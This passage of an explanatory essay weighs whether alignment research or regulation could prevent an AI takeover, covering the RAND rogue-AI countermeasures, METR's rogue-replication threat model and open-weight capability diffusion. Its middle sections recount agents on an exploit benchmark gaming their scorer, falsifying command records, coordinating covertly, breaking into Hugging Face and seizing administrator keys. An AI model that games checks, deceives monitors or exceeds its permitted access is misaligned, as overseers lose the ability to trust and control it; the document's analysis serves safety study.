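# Could alignment research prevent an AI takeover, and could markets or governments enforce alignment?

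## Alignment, takeover and two arguments that research would not help

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals, and keep to the limits, that its developers intend. It is a problem because developers write a fairly small program that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output comes close to what they want, rather than writing out the system's behaviour line by line. The learned numbers are called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the system and change it. Training and running a system both take compute (computing hardware and processing time), which for the largest systems means data centres full of specialised chips.

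Training of this kind strengthens whatever behavior scores well, which is not always what the developer intended. In one well-known case, researchers wanted a system to finish a simulated boat race and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The system drove the boat in a loop, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, because this scored higher. That flaw was harmless, but the fear is that a far more capable system with a similar flaw could gain power over people, who would then be unable to take it back.

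Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that a system acts on what humanity as a whole values. In the narrower sense used here, a perfectly aligned system can still do great harm if its developer tells it to.

### What alignment research produces

Much of the research produces training methods. For example, a developer may ask people to rate a system's answers, then train it towards the answers they prefer. Other researchers design tests to detect dangerous abilities or bad conduct before release, or find ways to inspect a model by studying its weights or reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

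*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international list of open problems, covers risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and control. Work on building trustworthy systems ranges from specifying what a system is for to verifying that it works as specified. Unsolved tasks include keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable enough to monitor, and checking that the AI systems that now supervise others at AI companies can be trusted to do so.

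The tools are imperfect even where researchers have full access. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

All of these methods require access to the system. Retraining a model requires its weights and the ability to change them, and testing it requires a copy that will answer questions under controlled conditions. What research can do for a given system therefore depends on who holds it.

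### Four stages of access

While a system is in training, its developer can still change the data or the rewards, run tests, inspect the system's internals, restart training, or delete the weights.

Once the developer deploys the system, the public can use it, but the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents. Mistakes can now harm people, but the developer can correct them because it can still watch what the system does, retrain it or withdraw it. Safeguards also work at this stage. These are the trained refusals, filters and access rules meant to stop harmful use or behaviour.

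If a developer publishes a model's weights (making it an open-weight model) or someone steals them, other people can run the model without the filters and access rules on the developer's servers. They can also train out its refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the spread of risk after a release of weights as irreversible, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. It therefore calls for methods that make a model reliably "unlearn" dangerous abilities, and for tools to trace harmful models in circulation. At this stage the developer has lost control of the model, but the new holders still control it. They can align it, leave it as it is or remove its alignment, and courts and police can in principle act against them.

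In the last stage, a system is running out of control, meaning no person or organisation can correct or stop it any longer. A system could reach this stage from any of the other three, for example by copying its weights out of a laboratory, or because a careless holder set it running with no way to recall it. Alignment research has to make its contribution before a system reaches this stage.

### Takeover, misuse and accident

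An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power over human affairs against people's will. An AI system can be out of control without taking over. For example, a copy that nobody can find on a hijacked server may have no power over human affairs.

Otto Barten, who writes on extinction risk for the Existential Risk Observatory, separates partial takeovers from full ones and reversible ones from irreversible ones. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and SammyDMartin, 2025) defines a takeover as the point after which people can no longer stop the AI.

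Misuse is different because the system does what a person wants, and the person wants something harmful. Barten and SammyDMartin call it a coup when people use AI to seize power, and keep "takeover" for misaligned systems. The two may look much the same from outside, since both could involve breaking into computers, manipulating people, and getting hold of money or infrastructure. In an accident, nobody is seeking power. In 2018, for example, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian after engineers had disabled its emergency braking, which was oversensitive and slowed down their work.

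Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and put malicious use in a separate class. That makes sense for a catalogue of risks, since a system can be unreliable or uncontrollable without anyone intending harm. But the difference between a system crashing and a system trying to take power matters a lot for the question of what alignment can prevent.

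The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligent AI would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than takeover itself. He sees this danger whether or not any system goes rogue. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) adds that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, so it may make things worse. The next two arguments are instead that alignment research would not prevent a takeover.

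### The too-late argument

1. Alignment methods need access to the running copy of a system, so that someone can retrain it, inspect it or switch it off.
2. A system that is out of control denies that access.
3. If the system is widely copied, it denies access everywhere, and deleting one copy leaves the rest.
4. Therefore no alignment method helps once a powerful system is out of control.

*Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 considered machines with which "we cannot efficiently interfere" once we have started them. He advised us to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into the machine is the one we really desire, which is a reason to work on alignment early.

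A recent and much more pessimistic version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to a space probe that no engineer can reach to fix. NASA had foreseen this difficulty and built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 the ground team sent an update to protect the ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA permanently lost contact. Yudkowsky argues that a repair channel only postpones the problem of access until something goes wrong with the channel itself. In an AI system, the equivalent channel would be the off switch or the developer's ability to retrain.

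Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn something by studying weaker systems first, but he thinks the lessons are a poor guide to more powerful ones, since any experiment people can survive involves a system that could not have killed them. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars is little help in deciding whether to trust them with a billion. One commenter under the post replied that lessons from earlier systems might or might not carry over, and that how far they do depends on the details.

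Neither Wiener nor Yudkowsky concludes that what people do beforehand makes no difference. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody wise would try to build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. The numbered argument does not show that earlier action makes no difference either, because its conclusion covers only the last of the four stages. To conclude that alignment research cannot protect people at all, one needs the further premise that nothing done in the earlier stages makes loss of control less likely or less harmful. That premise and the three numbered ones are the subject of "Whether anything can be done about a system already out of control".

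### The weakest-link argument

The other argument grants that alignment might work perfectly wherever people apply it.

1. One capable misaligned system is enough for a takeover, unless something stops it.
2. Many groups will be able to build such a system.
3. Some of them will not align it, whether from haste, indifference or failure.
4. Aligned systems will not stop it.
5. Therefore aligning some systems, or even most, does not prevent a takeover.

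The chance that at least one AI system is misaligned rises with the number of groups building them. If each of *n* groups builds one capable system, and each has an independent chance *p* of leaving it misaligned, the chance of at least one misaligned system is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, that is a little under 10 per cent for ten builders and about 63 per cent for a hundred. These figures are invented, and real builders are not independent, because they copy one another's methods and so may well succeed or fail together. But the formula still helps separate the things one might try to change. Better research, or pressure to apply it, lowers *p*, while keeping the technology in few hands lowers *n*. A good enough defence would prevent a single failure from being fatal.

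Yudkowsky restated the argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026). Preventing one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly less warm, but he argues that partial efforts against superintelligence don't bring proportionate benefits. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would delay the deaths slightly, not reduce them by 5 per cent. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the laboratory, he argues, its owners would replace him, and if data centres were legal only in Iceland, people elsewhere would be no safer. He infers that a ban has to hold everywhere.

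Another version of the argument does not require a misaligned system. *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* supposes that the first human-level systems obey orders and that more and more people come to own one. It argues that sooner or later an owner will order a system to hide, improve itself and seize control. This replaces premise 3 with a premise about human ambition. The result is misuse by the definitions above, at least at first, and better alignment would only make the system serve its owner more faithfully.

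The section "How fast capability spreads, and whether alignment spreads with it" covers premise 2, and "Control of chips and international agreements" covers whether states could make it false. Premise 3 depends on what could push builders to align their systems, which is the subject of "Whether customers and competition reward alignment", "Liability, insurance and licensed private regulators" and "Laws that bind developers, and what an inspector can check". Premises 1 and 4 are true or false together, because one bad system is enough only if nothing stops it. "Whether aligned systems could protect people from misaligned ones" covers both.

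### Barten's case for putting regulation first

Otto Barten (August 2023) gives the fullest statement of the weakest-link argument in his post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. He calls the risk "evolutionary". Barten considers AI systems that are safe by design irrelevant, because they do nothing to prevent somebody else from building a dangerous one. Possible safe designs include a system that only answers questions and one that stops when a result is good enough.

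Barten sees three ways out. An aligned AI could carry out what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a single intervention that prevents all rivals from being built. States could impose lasting regulation. Or defence could beat attack, so that aligned systems hold off misaligned ones indefinitely. In 2023 he thought that the leading laboratories had no intention of attempting a pivotal act, and he expected attack to beat defence, which left regulation.

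By "regulation", Barten means any measure that can limit any actor's access to advanced AI for any period of time, such as control of the necessary hardware or data. A duty to publish safety tests would not count. Barten argues that the world would need such regulation even if researchers solved alignment, because many people would run a powerful system without the safety measures. A state that could deny advanced AI to nearly everyone could also deny it to the leading laboratories, which would amount to a pause. If it could maintain the pause, it would remove the danger of takeover even with alignment unsolved. Barten concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation first, and that alignment could be left to industry, along with the burden of proving that its products are safe.

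Barten still sees value in alignment, since an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases or enrich everybody, and he does not want to stop companies that can show theirs is safe. He is also less certain than his title suggests. All three ways out look difficult to him, and he says that their chances are hard to quantify and that the list may be incomplete. He calls his preference for regulation a "personal bet".

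The first reply came the next day, from a reader who signs as rileyharris. The reader disputed the unqualified claim in the post's summary that aligning a powerful AI "would not reduce existential risk", arguing that an aligned AI could surely help people detect and prevent other systems that seek power. The reader accepted that some risk would remain, but thought even one aligned AI would make the world a lot safer.

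Barten answered by separating two tasks, stopping misaligned systems that already exist and preventing people from building them. The first is the contest between attack and defence, on which he had already taken a position. The second means overriding those people's wishes, which only a state could do lawfully, so an aligned AI would be a tool of enforcement. He called this a realistic option that "may reduce existential risk somewhat", though he thought it more urgent to get the regulation in place. With that concession, the claim that alignment does nothing against takeover becomes a claim about which job should come first.

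Another commenter on the original LessWrong post argued that the two jobs are hard to separate. In the commenter's view, the biggest obstacle to anything as drastic as a ban is doubt about how likely misalignment is, so research that demonstrates the danger, if it exists, may do more than anything else to persuade governments to act. Barten disagreed. In his experience, people readily believe that an AI might be misaligned but doubt that it will soon be powerful enough to take over, and he did not expect alignment research to do much to change that.

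## Whether anything can be done about a system already out of control

People can lose control of an AI system briefly or partially, so the argument that it is then too late to act doesn't cover every case. What they can still do depends mostly on where the system's copies are running and whether anyone can find them.

### Degrees of lost control

The mildest case is a contained lapse, in which a system does something nobody intended and someone stops it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from December 2025 at Amazon's cloud business. A coding agent, an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, had a routine bug to fix. It deleted the whole production environment and rebuilt it, which caused a 13-hour outage. After a lapse like this, the developer still has the machines and the model's weights, so it can repair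 the damage and retrain the model.

If the system escapes, copies of it run on machines the developer does not control. The developer can no longer retrain them or switch them off, but the owner of the machines can, and so can a cloud company or the police if they know where the copies are running.

In an unrecoverable escape, nobody can find all the copies. Only this condition fully counts as "out of control".

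People can also lose control without an AI escaping. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence work and AI, and found that as agents prove useful, the people in charge check their work less carefully and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Those people can still switch off or retrain the agents, so the too-late argument doesn't apply.

If an AI system has escaped and cannot be recovered, retraining one copy leaves the others unchanged. Software companies can fix products they have already shipped because those products check for updates, but an escaped system has no reason to accept an update.

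Deletion poses a different difficulty. A single surviving copy can produce more, so even a very good search may fail. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding any given copy, independently of the others. With 100 copies, their chance of finding every one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 500 copies, it is below 1 per cent.

Whether an escape becomes unrecoverable therefore depends a lot on how early somebody notices it. Bollinger and colleagues think outsiders using public information could detect some cases, though not in real time or with high confidence. They think the best place to look is the small number of cloud providers that run the most advanced models. Those companies are mostly not the ones now watching for dangerous AI behaviour.

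### Three emergency options

There may be ways to stop an escaped system even if nobody can retrain it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, examines three of them. Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He leaves out more local steps, such as cutting power to particular data centres, though he thinks they would probably be critical to any overall strategy.

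The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that induces sudden high voltages in wires and antennas on the ground and can destroy the electronics connected to them. At full strength, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But the pulse from one explosion is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

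Buildings also weaken the pulse. Metal siding and a lack of windows reduce it about tenfold, and large computing facilities may have better shielding than most buildings. Vermeer points out that nobody could test how well the method works without using it. The pulse might well bring down power grids, which would hurt both the AI and the people fighting it. The attack would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and they might retaliate. He concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting power to the machines would do less damage if the authorities know which ones to target.

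The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. Networks exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach, and if the largest backbone companies all withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. To force this, the US government would need simultaneous control of almost all of those companies, most of which are probably based abroad.

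It might be easier to attack the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the directory's 13 root servers. However, stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might manage without it.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, since it has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some of it.

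Any of these shutdowns would also disrupt banking, emergency services and the control systems of factories and utilities. Even a fully successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise the search without the internet.

The third option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing time the rogue AI needs. He also describes a "hunter/killer" AI that would find the rogue system and remove it. The hunter could have far more computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to use whatever it could find. But the hunter would need enough independence to beat an opponent with no restrictions, while staying aligned or under human control. Vermeer suspects that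 these two requirements may be incompatible, in which case the hunter could become a second runaway system.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative. Alignment research cannot change a system that has already escaped, but it may determine whether anyone can safely use the option he ranks highest, sending another AI to fight it. The too-late argument therefore goes slightly too far when it concludes that no alignment method helps after an escape. The section "Whether aligned systems could protect people from misaligned ones" discusses how much this kind of defence could achieve.

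### Rehearsing the crisis

RAND has also rehearsed how a government might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which about 50 people played the president's senior national security advisers. Roughly a third of them were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts.

The participants first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking control of factories.

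The participants could not settle on a response before they knew who was responsible. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should treat it as an act of war and move quickly to deter China around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They did not think a government could do both. They thought some steps were worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

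In every exercise, participants wanted to shut down infected machines, but they thought the government would be poor at doing so. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and private companies owned many of them. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to coordinate a response. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread that far. Most of what they asked for would have to exist before the crisis: a plan, a private line to Beijing, and backup systems for finance, food and health care.

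RAND wrote the AI's worldwide spread into the scenario, so the exercises are evidence about how well prepared the US government is, not about how likely such a spread is.

### Whether a system could spread that far

In 2023 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a system that keeps itself running, copies itself and acquires resources without human help. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes how this might lead to harm. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that shutting down hidden groups of such agents would probably be impractical for the authorities. METR still gave low priority to setting a specific test threshold for this danger, preferring to measure general autonomy.

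A rogue system has to get compute from somewhere, and sellers can refuse to deal with it. The more copies it runs, the more compute it has to buy and the easier it is to notice, which is a good reason to think it would stay small. These limits are less likely to eliminate it completely, because powerful chips are already in many hands and in countries with different rules. But a system surviving on a little compute would not necessarily be able to take over. It would face companies and governments with far more chips and, unless they had all stopped building AI, better systems of their own.

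Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems can do some of what escaping human control would require. In February and March, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" inside the companies, but could not make them robust against people actively trying to shut them down. In June, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that no AI system had fully demonstrated the abilities needed to escape and gather resources on its own, though the gap was closing quickly. They knew of no confirmed case of an AI system doing so in the real world.

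### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

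Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

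The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answers, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

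Nobody has fully explained why the attack faded. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. The next day it connected the activity with the break-in and began to contain it. By 23 July it had stopped all work with the family of models mainly responsible and locked away the weights, apart from one overlooked version that it found and shut down on 29 July.

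By the scale above, this was a contained lapse, though it was severe and took a long time to contain. The agents ran commands on other companies' machines, but once OpenAI knew what they were doing, it could stop the models without a worldwide search or the cooperation of strangers.

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. Agents began leaving one another messages during training in May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed this and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents that were using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator powers over the store. It took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed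 testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board by the following evening.

Then, on 19 July, agents running a different internal model used keys left behind by earlier agents to gain administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Yudkowsky's point about the Viking lander, that the repair channel can itself fail, applies here because developers rely on machines and monitoring tools to stop a system, and the system may be able to interfere with them.

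In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives the personal view that leading agents will probably be able, within six months, to set up a lasting covert deployment inside an AI company. They could then weaken the security meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. If this happened, an AI could become unrecoverable without leaving its developer's machines, because the developer would be unable to find all the copies.

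Two members of Congress cited the break-in when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, and California later sued OpenAI over the incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. That would help with contained lapses if somebody notices them in time, but it would do little about copies on other people's machines.

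### Prevention and cure

The evidence so far mostly supports the premises of the too-late argument. Retraining can't reach copies that nobody can find, and the emergency alternatives look bad. But alignment research could still protect people by preventing systems from getting out of control. Similarly, rabies treatment almost always fails once symptoms appear, which is a very good reason to vaccinate people before then.

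Vermeer likewise concludes that preventing the crisis is paramount, because he found no reliable remedy. He lists several possible means of prevention, such as alignment research, stopping AI development altogether, and using AI systems to guard other AI systems. He does not assess which would work best.

The Hugging Face incident is a fairly clear example of a problem that developers could have tackled earlier. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the break-in. When the behaviour emerged, OpenAI had complete access to the models. It had trained the main one to be highly persistent and to work with other agents.

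The agents' motive plausibly came from their training. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a discussion of METR's study from earlier in the year, argues that developers train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem. The models often cheat when a task is hard enough. If a training method had made OpenAI's agents report that a task was impossible instead of looking for a way round it, most of them would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face.

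The comparison with vaccines is limited because doctors can test a vaccine against the disease it is meant to prevent, whereas developers, as Yudkowsky objects, can only test alignment methods on systems weaker than the ones they will eventually need to align. This is a serious reason to doubt that prevention will succeed, but it is separate from the claim that help would come too late.

OpenAI could have learned from its agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in May, which were milder than the events of July but resembled them. But Cotra is not sure that people will get another warning this clear, because later systems might be better at hiding their actions and companies might cover up the problem.

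The lack of a cure makes prevention harder in one respect. With most technologies, engineers can tolerate some failures because they can repair the product and try again. If a sufficiently powerful system's escape would be permanent, alignment has to work on the first system that could escape this way and on every later one. The too-late argument is therefore a good reason to demand more evidence of safety before anyone runs a very capable system.

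Besides aligning AI, people can harden critical infrastructure in advance. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses work by RAND researchers who are optimistic about protecting it even from a superintelligent attacker. These defences would not require access to the rogue system. They would also work against a system doing exactly what a malicious owner wanted, whereas alignment would not.

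### What earlier alignment changes after an escape

A model copied outside its developer's control no longer has the developer's filters, but it keeps any trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth or accept being switched off. Alignment work could therefore still affect what a system does after its developer has lost access to it.

How much alignment helps depends on how the system got out. If thieves take a well-aligned model, it may keep refusing to do serious harm until they train the refusals out. If a careless owner lets a well-aligned model loose, perhaps nobody will ever try to change it, and it might even help people find its copies. The case of a system that escapes on its own is less hopeful, because its alignment has already failed in at least one important way.

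A system can be badly misaligned in one way and less so in another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to deceive an automated scorer. They learned to make the record show one command while they ran a different one, and METR found such false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Yet Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The false entries investigators found were small and obvious tests.

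Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. They would then have been much harder to find and stop, even with the same abilities. This suggests that the goals a system acquires in training can affect whether people can regain control of it.

The evidence for this is limited. METR examined only about a week of activity, and it relied heavily on one of the two models involved in the attack to read the transcripts, because there was far too much material for people to read. METR warns that the model's summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

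A few agents refused, and LessWrong readers discussing the investigation praised those refusals. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to trick people into giving the agents access, although it had found the stolen credentials and designed the first successful upload against Hugging Face. The refusals did not change the outcome. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

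## How fast capability spreads, and whether alignment spreads with it

The weakest-link argument assumes that many groups will be able to build a capable, misaligned system. Training a leading model from scratch is still so expensive that few companies attempt it. But anyone who obtains a finished model can run it, or change it with a little further training, for far less money. The number of groups that could have such a system therefore depends largely on how capabilities spread from the companies that develop them to everyone else, which researchers call diffusion.

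### Routes of diffusion

The quickest legal way to spread capability is to publish a model's weights, which a developer cannot undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which people could use only through its servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model's weights were public and people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. Licences also do little to control how published models are used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly prohibited.

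Theft gives the thief the same thing without the developer's consent. It can also immediately give others a company's best model, even if that model is far ahead of published ones. A leak has a similar effect. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online.

Someone without the weights can still train a new model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested it might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. People also disagree about how much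 ability distillation can transfer. The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that models made this way only appear to match the original on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the earlier GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills as an example.

Other groups may also rediscover a method, or read about it in a published paper. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai made GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, better at finding security flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A model can learn this way without a stronger model to imitate, so a complete ban on distillation would not prevent such training.

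The last way capability spreads is through falling training costs. Chips improve, and better training methods get more out of each chip. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, little more than a quarter as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

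### Why efficiency also helps the leaders

Companies with the most to spend can stay ahead of small groups even as training gets cheaper, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown. Cheaper training means more groups can afford to train a model to any given level, which the paper calls the "access effect". It also has a "performance effect", because everyone gets more for their money, and the biggest spenders can use the same improvements to reach new capabilities first.

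Both effects can occur together in a simple model where a laboratory's performance depends only on its training budget multiplied by the efficiency of compute, and efficiency grows by a factor *g* every year. A laboratory with budget *b* then reaches any given level log(*B*/*b*) ÷ log(*g*) years after a laboratory with the larger budget *B*. If the leader spends a hundred times as much and efficiency grows tenfold a year, the follower keeps gaining abilities it could not afford before, but always two years after the leader. Faster efficiency growth shortens the delay without eliminating it. These numbers are invented, and real followers can also copy methods or use published weights.

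Pilz, Heim and Brown infer that the largest developers will usually be the first to discover dangerous capabilities. They therefore want those developers to test for such capabilities, share what they learn and be careful about what they release. They also want governments to use the time before these capabilities become widely available to prepare for them.

This changes the weakest-link argument somewhat. The first system capable of a takeover will probably belong to one of a few rich companies, and if that system is misaligned, it may hardly matter how many others could have built one later. Alignment research that reaches only the leading companies would still address this first danger. It would not address the danger from followers' systems, but people would have some time before the followers caught up.

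### How far behind open-weight models are

The best evidence on how long capability might take to spread comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Researchers estimate how long ago a closed model first performed as well as a given open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates. Two other sources are *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

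| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability, average | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general capability | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
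| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. In its May estimate, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the leading models, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for individual models are less certain. Epoch gives a range of 148 to 159 for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later.

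AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge could usually solve 18 of them, while eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of February 2026.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. AISI treats this as weaker evidence, because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model might also get stuck because it is bad at long plans, even if it has the cyber skills for the next step.

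The figures differ partly because a model can be further behind on some kinds of work than others. AISI's two results are for the same model, which lags more on the longer task. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading models in cyber than overall.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It shrinks when a good open-weight model comes out, then grows as closed models improve, until another good open model is released. AISI and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release, while Epoch's four months is an average over a longer period, so Epoch's figure should be larger, other things being equal. It is smaller than CAISI's six months for general capability, so the choice of tests must matter as well.

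In CAISI's evaluations, the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models depends on the test. GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 per cent on three sets of competition mathematics problems, about the same as the best closed models, but these problems are too easy to reveal much of a gap. On an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80. Developers cannot train on unpublished tests, so these are probably a better guide to how a model performs on unfamiliar work.

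The organisations used different tests on different models, so the October figure does not show that open-weight models have been falling further behind since July. AISI's earlier measurements, which are more comparable, put the cyber lag at six to ten months for most of 2025, so by that measure the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026.

All these estimates also depend on release dates. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best models that exist than behind the best models on sale. On the other hand, AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly and made the gap look larger than it is.

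### A jump in ability and how fast others repeated it

The lag in months between open-weight and closed models measures how long ago the best closed models reached the level open-weight models have now. We can't infer from it when open-weight models will match today's best closed models. The spread of one dangerous skill in 2026 is a useful test.

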